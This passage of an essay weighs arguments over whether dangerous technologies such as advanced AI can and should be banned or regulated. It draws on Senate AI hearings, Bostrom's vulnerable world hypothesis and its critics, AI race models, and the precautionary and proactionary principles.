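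Companies compete in the same way for customers and investors. Rivalry also gives builders a moral argument that if they do not build a technology, someone worse will. This justifies building only if a worse group is likely to succeed soon enough that abstaining would achieve little, and if the builder's own work does not speed that group up. Builders easily overlook the last condition, but a leading laboratory shows its competitors what is possible and attracts money to the field.

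The belief that a worse rival will build the technology first can also be mistaken. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would get one first. The fear was reasonable at the start, but late in 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and the American work continued anyway.

### Inevitability in the U.S. Senate

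Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied how this reasoning affects legislators, using six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings had 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of recordings. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, such as the technology industry, universities and the media, then marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them by theme. Three ideas recurred: AI will bring tremendous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it to protect American values.

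William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle," because anyone can send AI software anywhere in the world. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Leach finds that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also assumed AI was inevitable, though he did not claim so outright. Altman said his company could give society time to adjust to the technology, or it could build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once, but he did not mention the option of not building it.

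Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, noted that some experts wanted to pause AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Leach infers that Blumenthal's belief in inevitability led him to conclude that Congress would not pass laws to slow AI or meaningfully shape it. Leach also argues that this belief makes legislators' work easier, because they don't have to solve problems they think nobody can affect.

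Blumenthal predicted that there would be no pause, but he did not oppose all legislation. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body should license companies developing advanced AI. His belief in inevitability seems to have led him to rule out stopping, but not regulation. His comparison to a gold rush without police is also an odd basis for fatalism, because nobody has yet tried to enforce the law in such a place.

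The study has other limits. Leach is openly critical of the industry and selected representative quotations without reporting how often each idea came up. Transcripts alone cannot show whether testimony changed a senator's mind. Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but 21 people testified, so the industry's exact share is unclear.

Leach's most useful finding is that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable, but also as so fragile that strict rules would stunt it. These claims conflict, because if American rules can stunt AI, law has some power over it. The witnesses could answer that strict rules would merely move the work to China, and Dally did urge the senators to preserve the U.S. lead. That answer resolves the contradiction, but it makes AI's inevitability depend on a prediction about diplomacy, that other countries would refuse to adopt the same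 rules.

### What the completion conjecture leaves open

Bostrom conjectures that people will obtain a capability if development efforts continue. He points out that someone could accept this and still believe that development will effectively cease. The conjecture is sometimes taken to prove that nobody can stop a technology, but it gives no reason to think that the efforts will continue.

A critic of bans can reply that the condition refers to science and technology as a whole. A ban on one technology would leave the rest of science running, so the condition would still hold and, under the conjecture, people would eventually obtain the forbidden capability. This is a fair reading, but Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be too difficult ever to develop, or people might never develop a feasible one even though research continues elsewhere. A ban that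 held forever on a technology with no substitute would be an example of the second. Using the conjecture to prove that such bans must fail therefore assumes the conclusion. Historical evidence is needed to determine whether people have ever left a tempting technology unbuilt.

The prediction that someone else will build a technology can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two laboratories would both prefer that neither built it, but each would rather build it than let the other have it alone. If each expects the other to build it, both will, and both predictions will be correct. But the outcome is avoidable, because neither would build it if each could verify that the other had stopped. Assurances would not restrain a laboratory that would build the technology whatever its rival did.

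Von Neumann's cultural argument has a similar weakness. He thought restraint was hardly imaginable because people in industrial societies believed so strongly in invention, but that belief can weaken. His prediction that people would intervene in the climate within a few decades also looks doubtful. He wrote of such powers that "once such possibilities become actual, they will be exploited," but more than 70 years later, nobody has deliberately changed the climate on the scale he described. Technical difficulty may explain this just as well as restraint does.

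### An excuse, and the price of delay

Critics also charge that the inevitability thesis excuses the people who invoke it, since nobody is to blame for a technology that was bound to arrive. Leach observes that Altman treats AI's arrival as a given although he has played a large part in developing it.

A claim that is convenient for the speaker may still be true, but the speaker's position affects how much it counts as evidence. Unlike an outsider, the head of a company who predicts that it will build a dangerous system is also announcing his own plans, and he could make the prediction less likely to come true by changing them. The fact that somebody else would have built the system does not excuse him, just as a court would not acquit a smuggler because other smugglers were waiting to take the job.

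Opponents of bans have a better argument that relies only on the claim about the long run. Suppose a ban delays a technology by ten years and then collapses. Everyone has lost ten years of its benefits, and if the chance of catastrophe is still 2 per cent, as it was before the delay, the ban has only postponed the danger. The delay was worthwhile only if people used the time to reduce the risk, or if ten more years of safety were worth more than the lost benefits.

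Von Neumann allowed that people could keep harmful knowledge separate for several years. Clancy argues that even this short a delay could matter a great deal if AI is about to transform society, because people could use the time to develop protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. He describes one possibility in which AI provides a defence against engineered viruses, and the outcome depends on whether the defence or the weapon comes first.

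Clancy's economic model also shows how much good would be lost if science slowed down generally. He estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. Leaving aside threats to civilization, he calculates that the benefits of science outweigh its new dangers as long as these cause extra deaths each year of less than about 0.15 per cent of the population, or about 12 million people in a world of 8 billion. The forecasts he considers the best available are substantially lower. Once he includes a small chance that science ends civilization, whether the benefits outweigh the dangers depends on whose forecasts one accepts and how much one values the distant future.

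Delay might even add to the danger. Clancy describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which people spend more on safety as they become richer. Slower growth can then prolong the period when they are able to destroy themselves but have not yet paid for adequate protection.

These calculations are about the speed of science as a whole. A ban on one technology would normally sacrifice far less, so a much smaller risk could justify it. But that holds only if people can stop one technology without stopping much of the science around it, and von Neumann denied that they can.

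## The view that binding global limits are needed because the feasible will be done

Von Neumann thought that only a worldwide authority could enforce a ban on dangerous science, and he counted this against such bans. Others agree with him about enforcement but conclude that the world should create one. Bostrom gives the fullest version of their argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), although he does not endorse it.

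### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones (mixed blessings or moderately harmful technologies). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. So if the urn contains a black ball and they keep drawing, they will eventually draw it.

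Bostrom's main illustration starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, on which reactors and atomic bombs depend. Making a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which it needed only a battery, a metal object and some glass.

Szilard would first try to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. Suppose he then convinced President Roosevelt, and the United States banned nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government could not explain the ban publicly without revealing the secret. Physicists who had lost their jobs would wonder what was so dangerous, and some would work it out and tell their friends. Somebody who thought the ban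 was wrong might publish the method, government employees would leak it, and spies would carry it abroad. Even if nobody in America talked, scientists in other countries would make the same discovery.

The government could try to confiscate the ingredients instead, but people would hide batteries, and broken glass would lie around for years. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed, people live without glass or electricity, and the police raid homes and execute anyone who has forbidden materials.

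The story is convincing for a weapon made from things everyone owns, but it applies much less to a technology that requires rare materials or enormous factories. Bostrom partly credits treaties and other nonproliferation efforts with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states to nine.

### What the hypothesis says

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition." Devastation here means what he counts as a global catastrophe, and he specifies that an economic collapse qualifies if it more than halves world output for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the present world order, which has three features:

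- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments pursue money, power or convenience, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He calls these few the "apocalyptic residual."

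Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, because the world could leave the semi-anarchic condition in time.

He describes four kinds of vulnerability. In the "easy nukes" kind (Type 1), small groups can cause mass destruction too easily. What counts as too easy depends on how much damage each group could do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could use that year to make a germ that would kill billions after a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

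In the "safe first strike" kind (Type 2a), powerful states have an incentive to cause the destruction. Each Cold War superpower kept nuclear missiles on submarines, so neither could expect to destroy the other's whole arsenal in a surprise attack. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track. Whichever side struck first would then survive relatively unharmed, and either might attack for fear that the other was about to.

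In the "worse global warming" scenario (Type 2b), a great many people each do slight damage. Greenhouse gases would warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Hardly anyone would want that, but each person would still gain by burning cheap fuel. He suggests that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of income might be enough to tempt half the world's population to do such damage.

The last kind, "surprising strangelets" (Type 0), is an accident that better cooperation would not have prevented. A physics experiment might start a process that converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists calculate that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong, as they were for the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954. American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, and 8 at most. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had assumed that one form of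 lithium would not contribute. Bostrom observes that it was lucky they made this mistake and not one in the earlier calculation of whether an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

### What he would do about it

Bostrom first considers restricting technology as a remedy, but he finds this "exceedingly unpromising" in its general form. He counts ideas and ways of organizing people as technology, so halting its development would mean halting nearly all invention everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that it would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently.

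He does support giving up particular lines of research, such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium. Laser enrichment could let a country make bomb material with less energy and in a smaller plant, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that risk.

More broadly, Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people will eventually build everything they can, it still matters whether the defence arrives before the weapon. Timing also gives individual scientists a reason to abstain from dangerous research, because their work brings the danger closer. Bostrom points out that if it did not, the work would be a waste of effort.

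But getting the order right does not help if no adequate defence is possible or if defence is always much harder than attack. Bostrom's general solution relies on two powers that governments lack.

One is preventive policing good enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon," in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, who can send the police or a drone. He calculates that governments could watch everyone on Earth for less than 1 per cent of world economic output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year.

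The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when they would rather not. Surveillance at home would not prevent a safe first strike, because the states running it would be the ones tempted to attack. A world authority could order them to dismantle their nuclear weapons and inspect as intrusively as necessary. It could also compel a reluctant state to police its own citizens, which matters if one person anywhere could start a pandemic that kills billions. For the purposes of Bostrom's hypothesis, a dominant superpower could take the place of a world government if it could impose its will in an emergency.

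Bostrom doubts that there would be time to create such powers after a black ball appears. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. If somebody posted a simple recipe for mass destruction online, governments might have days or hours to respond. They could build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but Bostrom admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it.

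### The arithmetic of many actors

Small chances add up quickly when many people can build something. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of building a forbidden technology, and their decisions are independent. The chance that none of them builds it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. For *n* actors who each have a chance *p*, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

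| Number of actors | 5% chance each | 2.5% chance each | 0.5% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 5% |
| 100 | over 99% | 92% | 39% |

If one of the ten laboratories gives up the technology, the chance that somebody builds it falls only from 40 to 37 per cent. If a rule halves each laboratory's chance of building it, the total falls to 22 per cent. This is the simplest reason to prefer a rule that binds everyone over one laboratory's restraint. But even a binding rule may only delay the technology. If these chances are per decade and stay constant, the chance that somebody builds it within 50 years is 92 per cent without the rule and 72 per cent with it. Lasting safety requires each actor's chance to be close to zero, or the number of capable actors to stay small.

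The calculation assumes that the laboratories are independent, but real laboratories influence one another. If they all face the same technical obstacle, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the total will be lower than 40 per cent. If each builds mainly because it fears the others, one laboratory's public decision to stop could reduce the total by much more than three points.

Good intentions do not solve the problem. Bostrom uses the term "unilateralist's curse" for situations in which people share the same goals but judge the evidence differently, and any one of them can act alone. Whether anyone acts then depends on whoever is most optimistic about the action. In the late 1970s, for example, the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb, despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. The article's author believed that secrecy helped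 the nuclear establishment carry on unchallenged, and one magazine could publish the secrets no matter how many others thought it unwise.

Suppose five scientists discover how to make a dangerous virus, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the world would benefit from publication. If each decides alone, the chance that at least one publishes is 41 per cent. If all five accept a majority vote, at least three must make the same mistake for publication to go ahead, and the chance falls below 1 per cent. In a 2016 paper, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem as the "unilateralist's curse" and recommended a "principle of conformity," under which people in this position defer to the group's judgment.

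This is a good argument for deciding together, but not necessarily for prohibition, since the majority may vote to go ahead. If each of the five had a veto instead, the same arithmetic would give a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them would wrongly block something useful. The vote must also bind the losers, which is easy to arrange among five colleagues and much harder among governments.

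Rivals who want different things face a further problem. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the team's safety level. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

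Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by an amount *d*. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the rival can expect a value of *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The rival would rather win if its own safety level is higher than that, but to overtake the leader it has to reduce its safety below *s* − *d*. It gains by doing this whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety is no higher than *d*/*e* (or 1, if that is smaller). With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the enmity doubles to 0.8, the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent.

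More competitors also increase the danger, because the leader's advantage tends to shrink. If skill is spread evenly over some range, the average gap between the best two teams is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's abilities. Requiring laboratories to disclose their progress could therefore intensify a race if no rule limits what they do with the information.

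A rule that imposed the same high safety level on every team would end the competition to cut corners, and the most skilled team would win. The rule would have to cover every serious competitor, because careful teams would lose to an exempt one. The model supports a binding safety standard rather than a ban. It would support a ban only if no level of precaution were good enough, but in the model a team that chooses a safety level of 1 never causes a disaster.

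### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson answered a draft of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 blog post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Many people in the technology industry were warning that small groups could do ever more damage with guns, germs, planes and computers. Hanson said he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them.

He also cited the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago, and Sandberg, who had looked at an index of weapon lethality. The index rises ever faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but a Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

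These observations are evidence against the claim that the world is already sliding towards easy nukes, but they are weaker evidence against Bostrom's worry, which is about a sudden discovery. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the U.S. Naval Academy, said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." No record of earlier explosions would have shown Leahy that he was wrong.

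Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, but once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry, one of them could use a little oxygen and a strong spark to start a blaze that consumed everything in its path. He has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how a civilization could be vulnerable for its entire history without any trend that revealed the danger.

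Hanson's doubts also apply only to small groups. The destructive power of states has grown, to a peak of about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, so vulnerabilities like the safe first strike do not depend on small groups becoming more destructive.

Still, if the absence of a trend is not evidence against the hypothesis, it is hard to say what would be. Nielsen accepts that nobody can test it in the usual way, because it covers every technology people might ever invent. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis," which holds that capabilities that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely, even if governments remain as weak as they are now. He says most people in advanced technology assume a friendly world without arguing for it. People judge between the two hypotheses largely by the intuitions of their profession. Physicists, who know how simple rules can produce shocking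 results, tend to expect more surprises than economists do.

Hanson has a second objection, which this exchange does not answer. Lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law," and he worries that extreme scenarios similarly make bad policy. He argues that anyone who imagines an unlikely disaster that stronger government would prevent should also imagine the unlikely disasters that stronger government would cause.

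### When the cure is the catastrophe

Bostrom lists several such disasters himself. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. A world government would be a single point of failure, because a bad ideology that captured it might never have to compete with a better one. He says little about these dangers because he considers them well known, and he does not judge whether the powers he describes would be desirable overall.

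*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay written for a contest in criticism of effective altruism, argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk. A government that must prevent every catastrophe must first stay in power, so it would have reason to crush dissent and suppress any invention that threatened its position. It would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself, including nuclear weapons to deter revolt and AI to watch everyone. States caused the deaths that come closest to Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity. By the essay's figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed over 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's.

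The essay also argues that a government able to prevent a catastrophe might not do so. Most states could reduce pollution within their borders today, but they spend billions on subsidies for fossil fuels because powerful groups benefit. A world state would face the same lobbying and would have no rivals whose better results could expose its failures.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) describe a "Stomp Reflex," the habit governments have of seizing emergency powers when frightened. The threat of nuclear war, for example, led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where governments had more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size of the disaster. They also argue that the states, armies and large companies most likely to create dangerous technologies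 are often the ones that would run the surveillance.

Bostrom's defenders reply that governments could design the system so that several independent bodies must consent before anyone can use it, and so that officials see only the information they need. Bostrom also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic. Nielsen finds the proposal alarming, but he asks whether people could develop "provably beneficial surveillance," with guarantees at least as strong as today's liberties. He is encouraged that past surveillance systems mostly served the regime and had little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious improvements to try. But nobody has yet built such a system on a large scale, and it would have to resist capture for as long as the danger lasted.

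The choice depends on comparing two uncertain risks. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance this century that a black ball devastates civilization, and surveillance would cut that to 1 per cent. If a permanent world tyranny would be equally bad, surveillance is worth having only if it adds less than 9 percentage points to the chance of one. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. There are many historical examples of tyranny but none of a black ball, which is still hypothetical.

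The objection is strongest where anybody could cause the catastrophe with household materials, because preventing it would then require watching everyone. If a technology depends on a few factories or a scarce material, inspectors can watch those and leave everyone else alone. In biology, Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that private buyers would not own the machines. The essay accepts that agreement and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons technology and that modest policing of the riskiest technologies might help. A global ban therefore does not have to involve watching everyone, as long as the forbidden technology remains difficult to make.

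### Is stopping really so hopeless?

Cremer and Kemp think that researchers on existential risk propose surveillance because they have ruled out the obvious alternative of not developing dangerous technologies. In their view, the field's leading texts present technology as arriving almost by itself, so that people can only prepare for it or influence the order of arrival. They call this technological determinism and say that most scholars who study technology and society reject it. During the early industrial revolution, for example, water mills were more efficient and reliable than steam engines, but factory owners chose steam because they could put the engines in towns with a large and desperate workforce.

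Cremer and Kemp also consider an outright ban simpler than differential development. To develop technologies differentially, somebody must predict which inventions will be dangerous, years before they exist, and then slow some and speed up others across the world. As an example of a ban, they cite the 1976 treaty against using environmental modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research on weather warfare.

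Part of their criticism misrepresents Bostrom's position. They write that he considers it "hardly realistic" to discontinue certain technologies, but he uses those words about stopping technological development altogether. They call surveillance his "preferred solution," although he withholds judgment on it. His hypothesis is conditional, and he openly favours abandoning laser enrichment and work on biological weapons.

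But he does conclude, after little argument, that restricting technology holds "only limited promise." His detailed account of a failed ban concerns the weapon made of glass and metal, which is close to the hardest possible case. He gives no comparable analysis of a worldwide ban on something expensive and conspicuous. His claim that general relinquishment would be an existential catastrophe also depends on the wider definition of "existential catastrophe," which Cremer and Kemp reject.

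Narrower bans also have a practical weakness. According to the essay, a ban on laser enrichment would mostly stop companies such as General Electric and Hitachi, which want the technology for power stations. North Korea would ignore the ban, so it would slow the useful applications more than the dangerous one. This is a serious problem for a treaty that some countries refuse to join, and one reason people who favour limits want them to be global and backed by force.

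### Looking into the urn

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as a blind draw from an urn. If people could identify the catastrophic technologies, Bostrom's "black balls", beforehand, they could choose not to develop them. Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, which show what a player must invent first to unlock each technology. Experts would then assess the dangers of each branch.

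Ćirković compares relinquishment to repairing a broken car. An owner who knows nothing about engines might despair of finding the fault among thousands of parts, or buy a new car. A good mechanic knows roughly how the parts fit together and repairs the one that failed. Ćirković argues that relinquishment likewise looks hopeless only to people who have no map of technologies. Engineers already use expert surveys, patent analysis and computer models to rank technologies in single industries such as aerospace, though he admits that a complete map is far off.

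Nobody has seen a completed tree of technology, however, the way a mechanic has seen thousands of engines. The essay notes that if nuclear war killed billions, quantum mechanics would turn out to have been a black ball, which no one would have guessed when physicists developed it. A good map would also be dangerous to publish. Nielsen recounts an interview in which the bomb designer Ted Taylor said that a crude nuclear device could be very simple, but refused to describe it. Another physicist read the interview and worked out a design, and the difficulty of getting plutonium was the only obstacle to building it. Whoever drew the map would have to keep parts of it secret, which raises Szilard's dilemma again.

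The other half of Ćirković's proposal concerns the apocalyptic residual, the people who might want to destroy civilization. He takes the name Ye Wenjie from a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, so resisting it would leave fewer people who want to use a black ball. A novel is not evidence that this happens often, but if it does, a global surveillance state might create some of the people it was meant to catch.

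Bostrom estimates that even halving the number of people who would use an easy means of mass destruction would reduce the danger by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many it would take to devastate civilization with a given technology. It might take one person, or ten, or a thousand. If the threshold is equally likely to fall within each tenfold step, halving the number of people covers only about three-tenths of one step. Over a range of three to six steps, that makes a difference in 5 to 10 per cent of cases. In the rest, either there were already too few such people or half of them would still be enough.

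## The view that dangerous technologies should be regulated, not forbidden

Many lawyers and economists who study risk accept that a new technology might cause a catastrophe but do not conclude that the law should prohibit it. They point out that prohibition harms people too, and they think licences, safety tests, insurance and temporary halts can remove much of the danger while preserving the benefits.

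### When caution forbids everything

They mainly argue against the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious or irreversible harm. Weak versions only allow regulators to act without proof of danger. Strong versions, such as the Wingspread Declaration issued by a meeting of environmentalists in 1998, put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something new.

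Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strong version of the precautionary principle "literally paralyzing." It forbids any step that creates a risk to health or the environment, but in the cases regulators argue about, every option does, including doing nothing. Suppose a regulator keeps a medicine off the market until its maker proves it safe. That protects some patients from side effects, while others die of the disease the medicine would have treated. Approving the medicine and withholding it both create risks, so the principle forbids both.

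Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle seems to offer guidance, even though it forbids everything, because people apply it to only some risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, so the harm a technology might do troubles them more than the benefits they would forgo. They tend to think of nature as kind. They worry about plane crashes, which come easily to mind, but pay little attention to heat waves. When people consider one problem at a time, they also overlook the harm that a regulation does elsewhere. These habits help explain the principle's popularity, but they do not show that any particular fear is mistaken.

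Defenders of precaution reply that the risks on the two sides are often unequal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* gives the example of offshore oil. Drilling risks a catastrophic and irreversible spill, whereas saving enough energy to need fewer wells carries "no appreciable risk." This is a good answer where a safe substitute exists. It also suggests that the precautionary principle could avoid paralysis if it applied only to catastrophes and ignored the ordinary risks on both sides.

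Even that narrower rule can forbid every option. *The Great Downside Dilemma for Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) describes a plan to cool the planet by putting particles into the stratosphere to block some sunlight. The particles would fall out within about five or ten years, so people would have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the work, temperatures would rise quickly when the survivors were least able to cope, and Baum thinks the combination could cause human extinction. But without the particles, global warming might eventually make parts of the world so hot and humid that people could not survive outdoors. Both choices might end in catastrophe, so a rule against risking catastrophe gives no way to choose between them. Baum thinks the decision depends on how large the risk is and how bad life would be without the technology.

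### A principle for catastrophes that still counts costs

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) still supports special precautions against the worst cases, for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion deaths, for example, sounds remote, but its expected toll is a million deaths. Politicians also delay, because the costs of precaution are immediate and the benefits may come long after they leave office. And sometimes nobody can assign a probability to the danger, so regulators cannot calculate the expected harm and compare it with the cost of preventing it.

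Economists call this last situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Maximin, which judges options by their worst case, looks most attractive here. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) accepts that such uncertainty is real but thinks that regulators who don't know the odds can still usefully ask how much worse this worst case is than the others, and what people would lose by ruling it out.

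The second question matters because spending on one precaution leaves less for others. Sunstein imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious dangers that are very likely. If it spends whatever it takes to eliminate the first catastrophe, it may have nothing left for the rest, including a danger with a 90 per cent chance of happening. A ban may also prevent what he calls "miracles," the unlikely but enormous benefits of a new technology.

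This objection to bans is much weaker than the charge of paralysis. Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. In such cases, he would rather take too many precautions than too few. He would therefore allow a ban, but only after someone had compared it with less burdensome precautions and assessed its disadvantages.

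### More and the freedom to innovate

The philosopher Max More would make a ban harder to justify. He is the best-known advocate of the proactionary principle, which came out of a 2004 meeting organized by the Extropy Institute, a group that wanted to use technology to overcome human limits. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to restrict a technology. Under the principle, decision makers should consider restrictions only if the harm is both probable and severe, and should keep them in proportion to it. They should also count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms, treat natural and man-made dangers alike, and set a date for reconsidering their decisions.

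In the document, More argued that a strict precautionary principle would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays if people had applied it. He preferred compensating people and repairing damage to prohibiting the activity, and wanted societies to learn by acting as well as by anticipating. He also suggested industry standards, self-regulation and public report cards for companies. He feared that a global regulator would impose the most restrictive country's policy on everyone.

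His examples are all technologies whose early failures people survived. Early X-ray workers suffered burns and cancers, and their successors learned to use shielding, but after an extinction no one would be left to learn from the mistake.

The principle also has conflicting implications for a catastrophe that has never happened. It puts irreversible effects ahead of temporary ones, which seems to favour banning a technology that might cause extinction. But it also puts immediate threats ahead of distant ones and proven threats ahead of hypothetical ones, and a threat of extinction can't be proven until it is too late. More's demand for a review date is easier to accept, because even a justified ban can remain in force after the reasons for it have gone.

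### Laws written too early

A legal version of the same argument is that existing law is usually enough. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that courts can already punish fraud, compensate the injured and enforce contracts, regardless of the technology involved. He thinks new laws aimed at particular technologies should be rare, modest and general, because legislators tend to marvel at an invention, then fear it, then overreact.

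The Catholic Church at first praised the printing press as a "divine art." After printers spread the Reformation, the Church required prior approval for new books and drew up an index of forbidden ones. The English Crown licensed printers and censored their work. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. The U.S. Senate held hearings, and publishers adopted a code of self-censorship that constrained American comics for decades.

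Dickinson also explains why early laws tend to be bad. Legislators have to guess how a technology will develop, and a wrong guess can lock in an early design. Large companies have the most to gain from shaping the rules and the most money to spend on it. Revising a regulation is so slow and legally risky that agencies leave outdated ones in place. Compliance can also be so burdensome that a small company stops operating in a state, as the social network Bluesky did when Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages.

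The historical cases are good evidence that frightened authorities overreact, but they concern books and comics, where the feared harm was mostly to morals or to the authorities themselves. In other cases, authorities have reacted too slowly. A British government inquiry linked asbestos dust to lung disease in 1930, but Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1999. American courts made manufacturers pay, as Dickinson's approach requires, but only after workers had been breathing the dust for decades. The largest manufacturer, Johns-Manville, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims.

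His objections apply to licensing at least as much as to bans. An established company can profit from a licence that its smaller rivals cannot afford, whereas a complete ban leaves no licence holders to protect. But companies sometimes lobby for bans on competing products. *Differential Technology Development* cites Canada's long prohibition of margarine, for which the dairy industry was largely responsible.

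### Licences, tests and insurance

Licensing allows the state to approve a competent laboratory and refuse a careless one, inspect both, and tighten the licence conditions as people learn more. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, a regulator could have made better monitoring a condition of OpenAI's licence. A ban would stop the competent laboratory as well as the careless one, and inspectors would have no lawful work to learn from. Regulators can also require licensed companies to report near misses, which can reveal some of the same problems as an accident without anyone dying.

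Regulators learn mainly from accidents, and their main penalty is revoking a licence. They can do neither if the first serious accident causes human extinction. Near misses can help regulators anticipate such an accident only if they resemble it closely enough.

Requiring proof of safety before deployment avoids some of this difficulty. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because its maker's evidence of safety was inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, but relatively few in the United States. The requirement kept thalidomide off the American market but still allowed safe sedatives, which a ban on all sedatives would have excluded.

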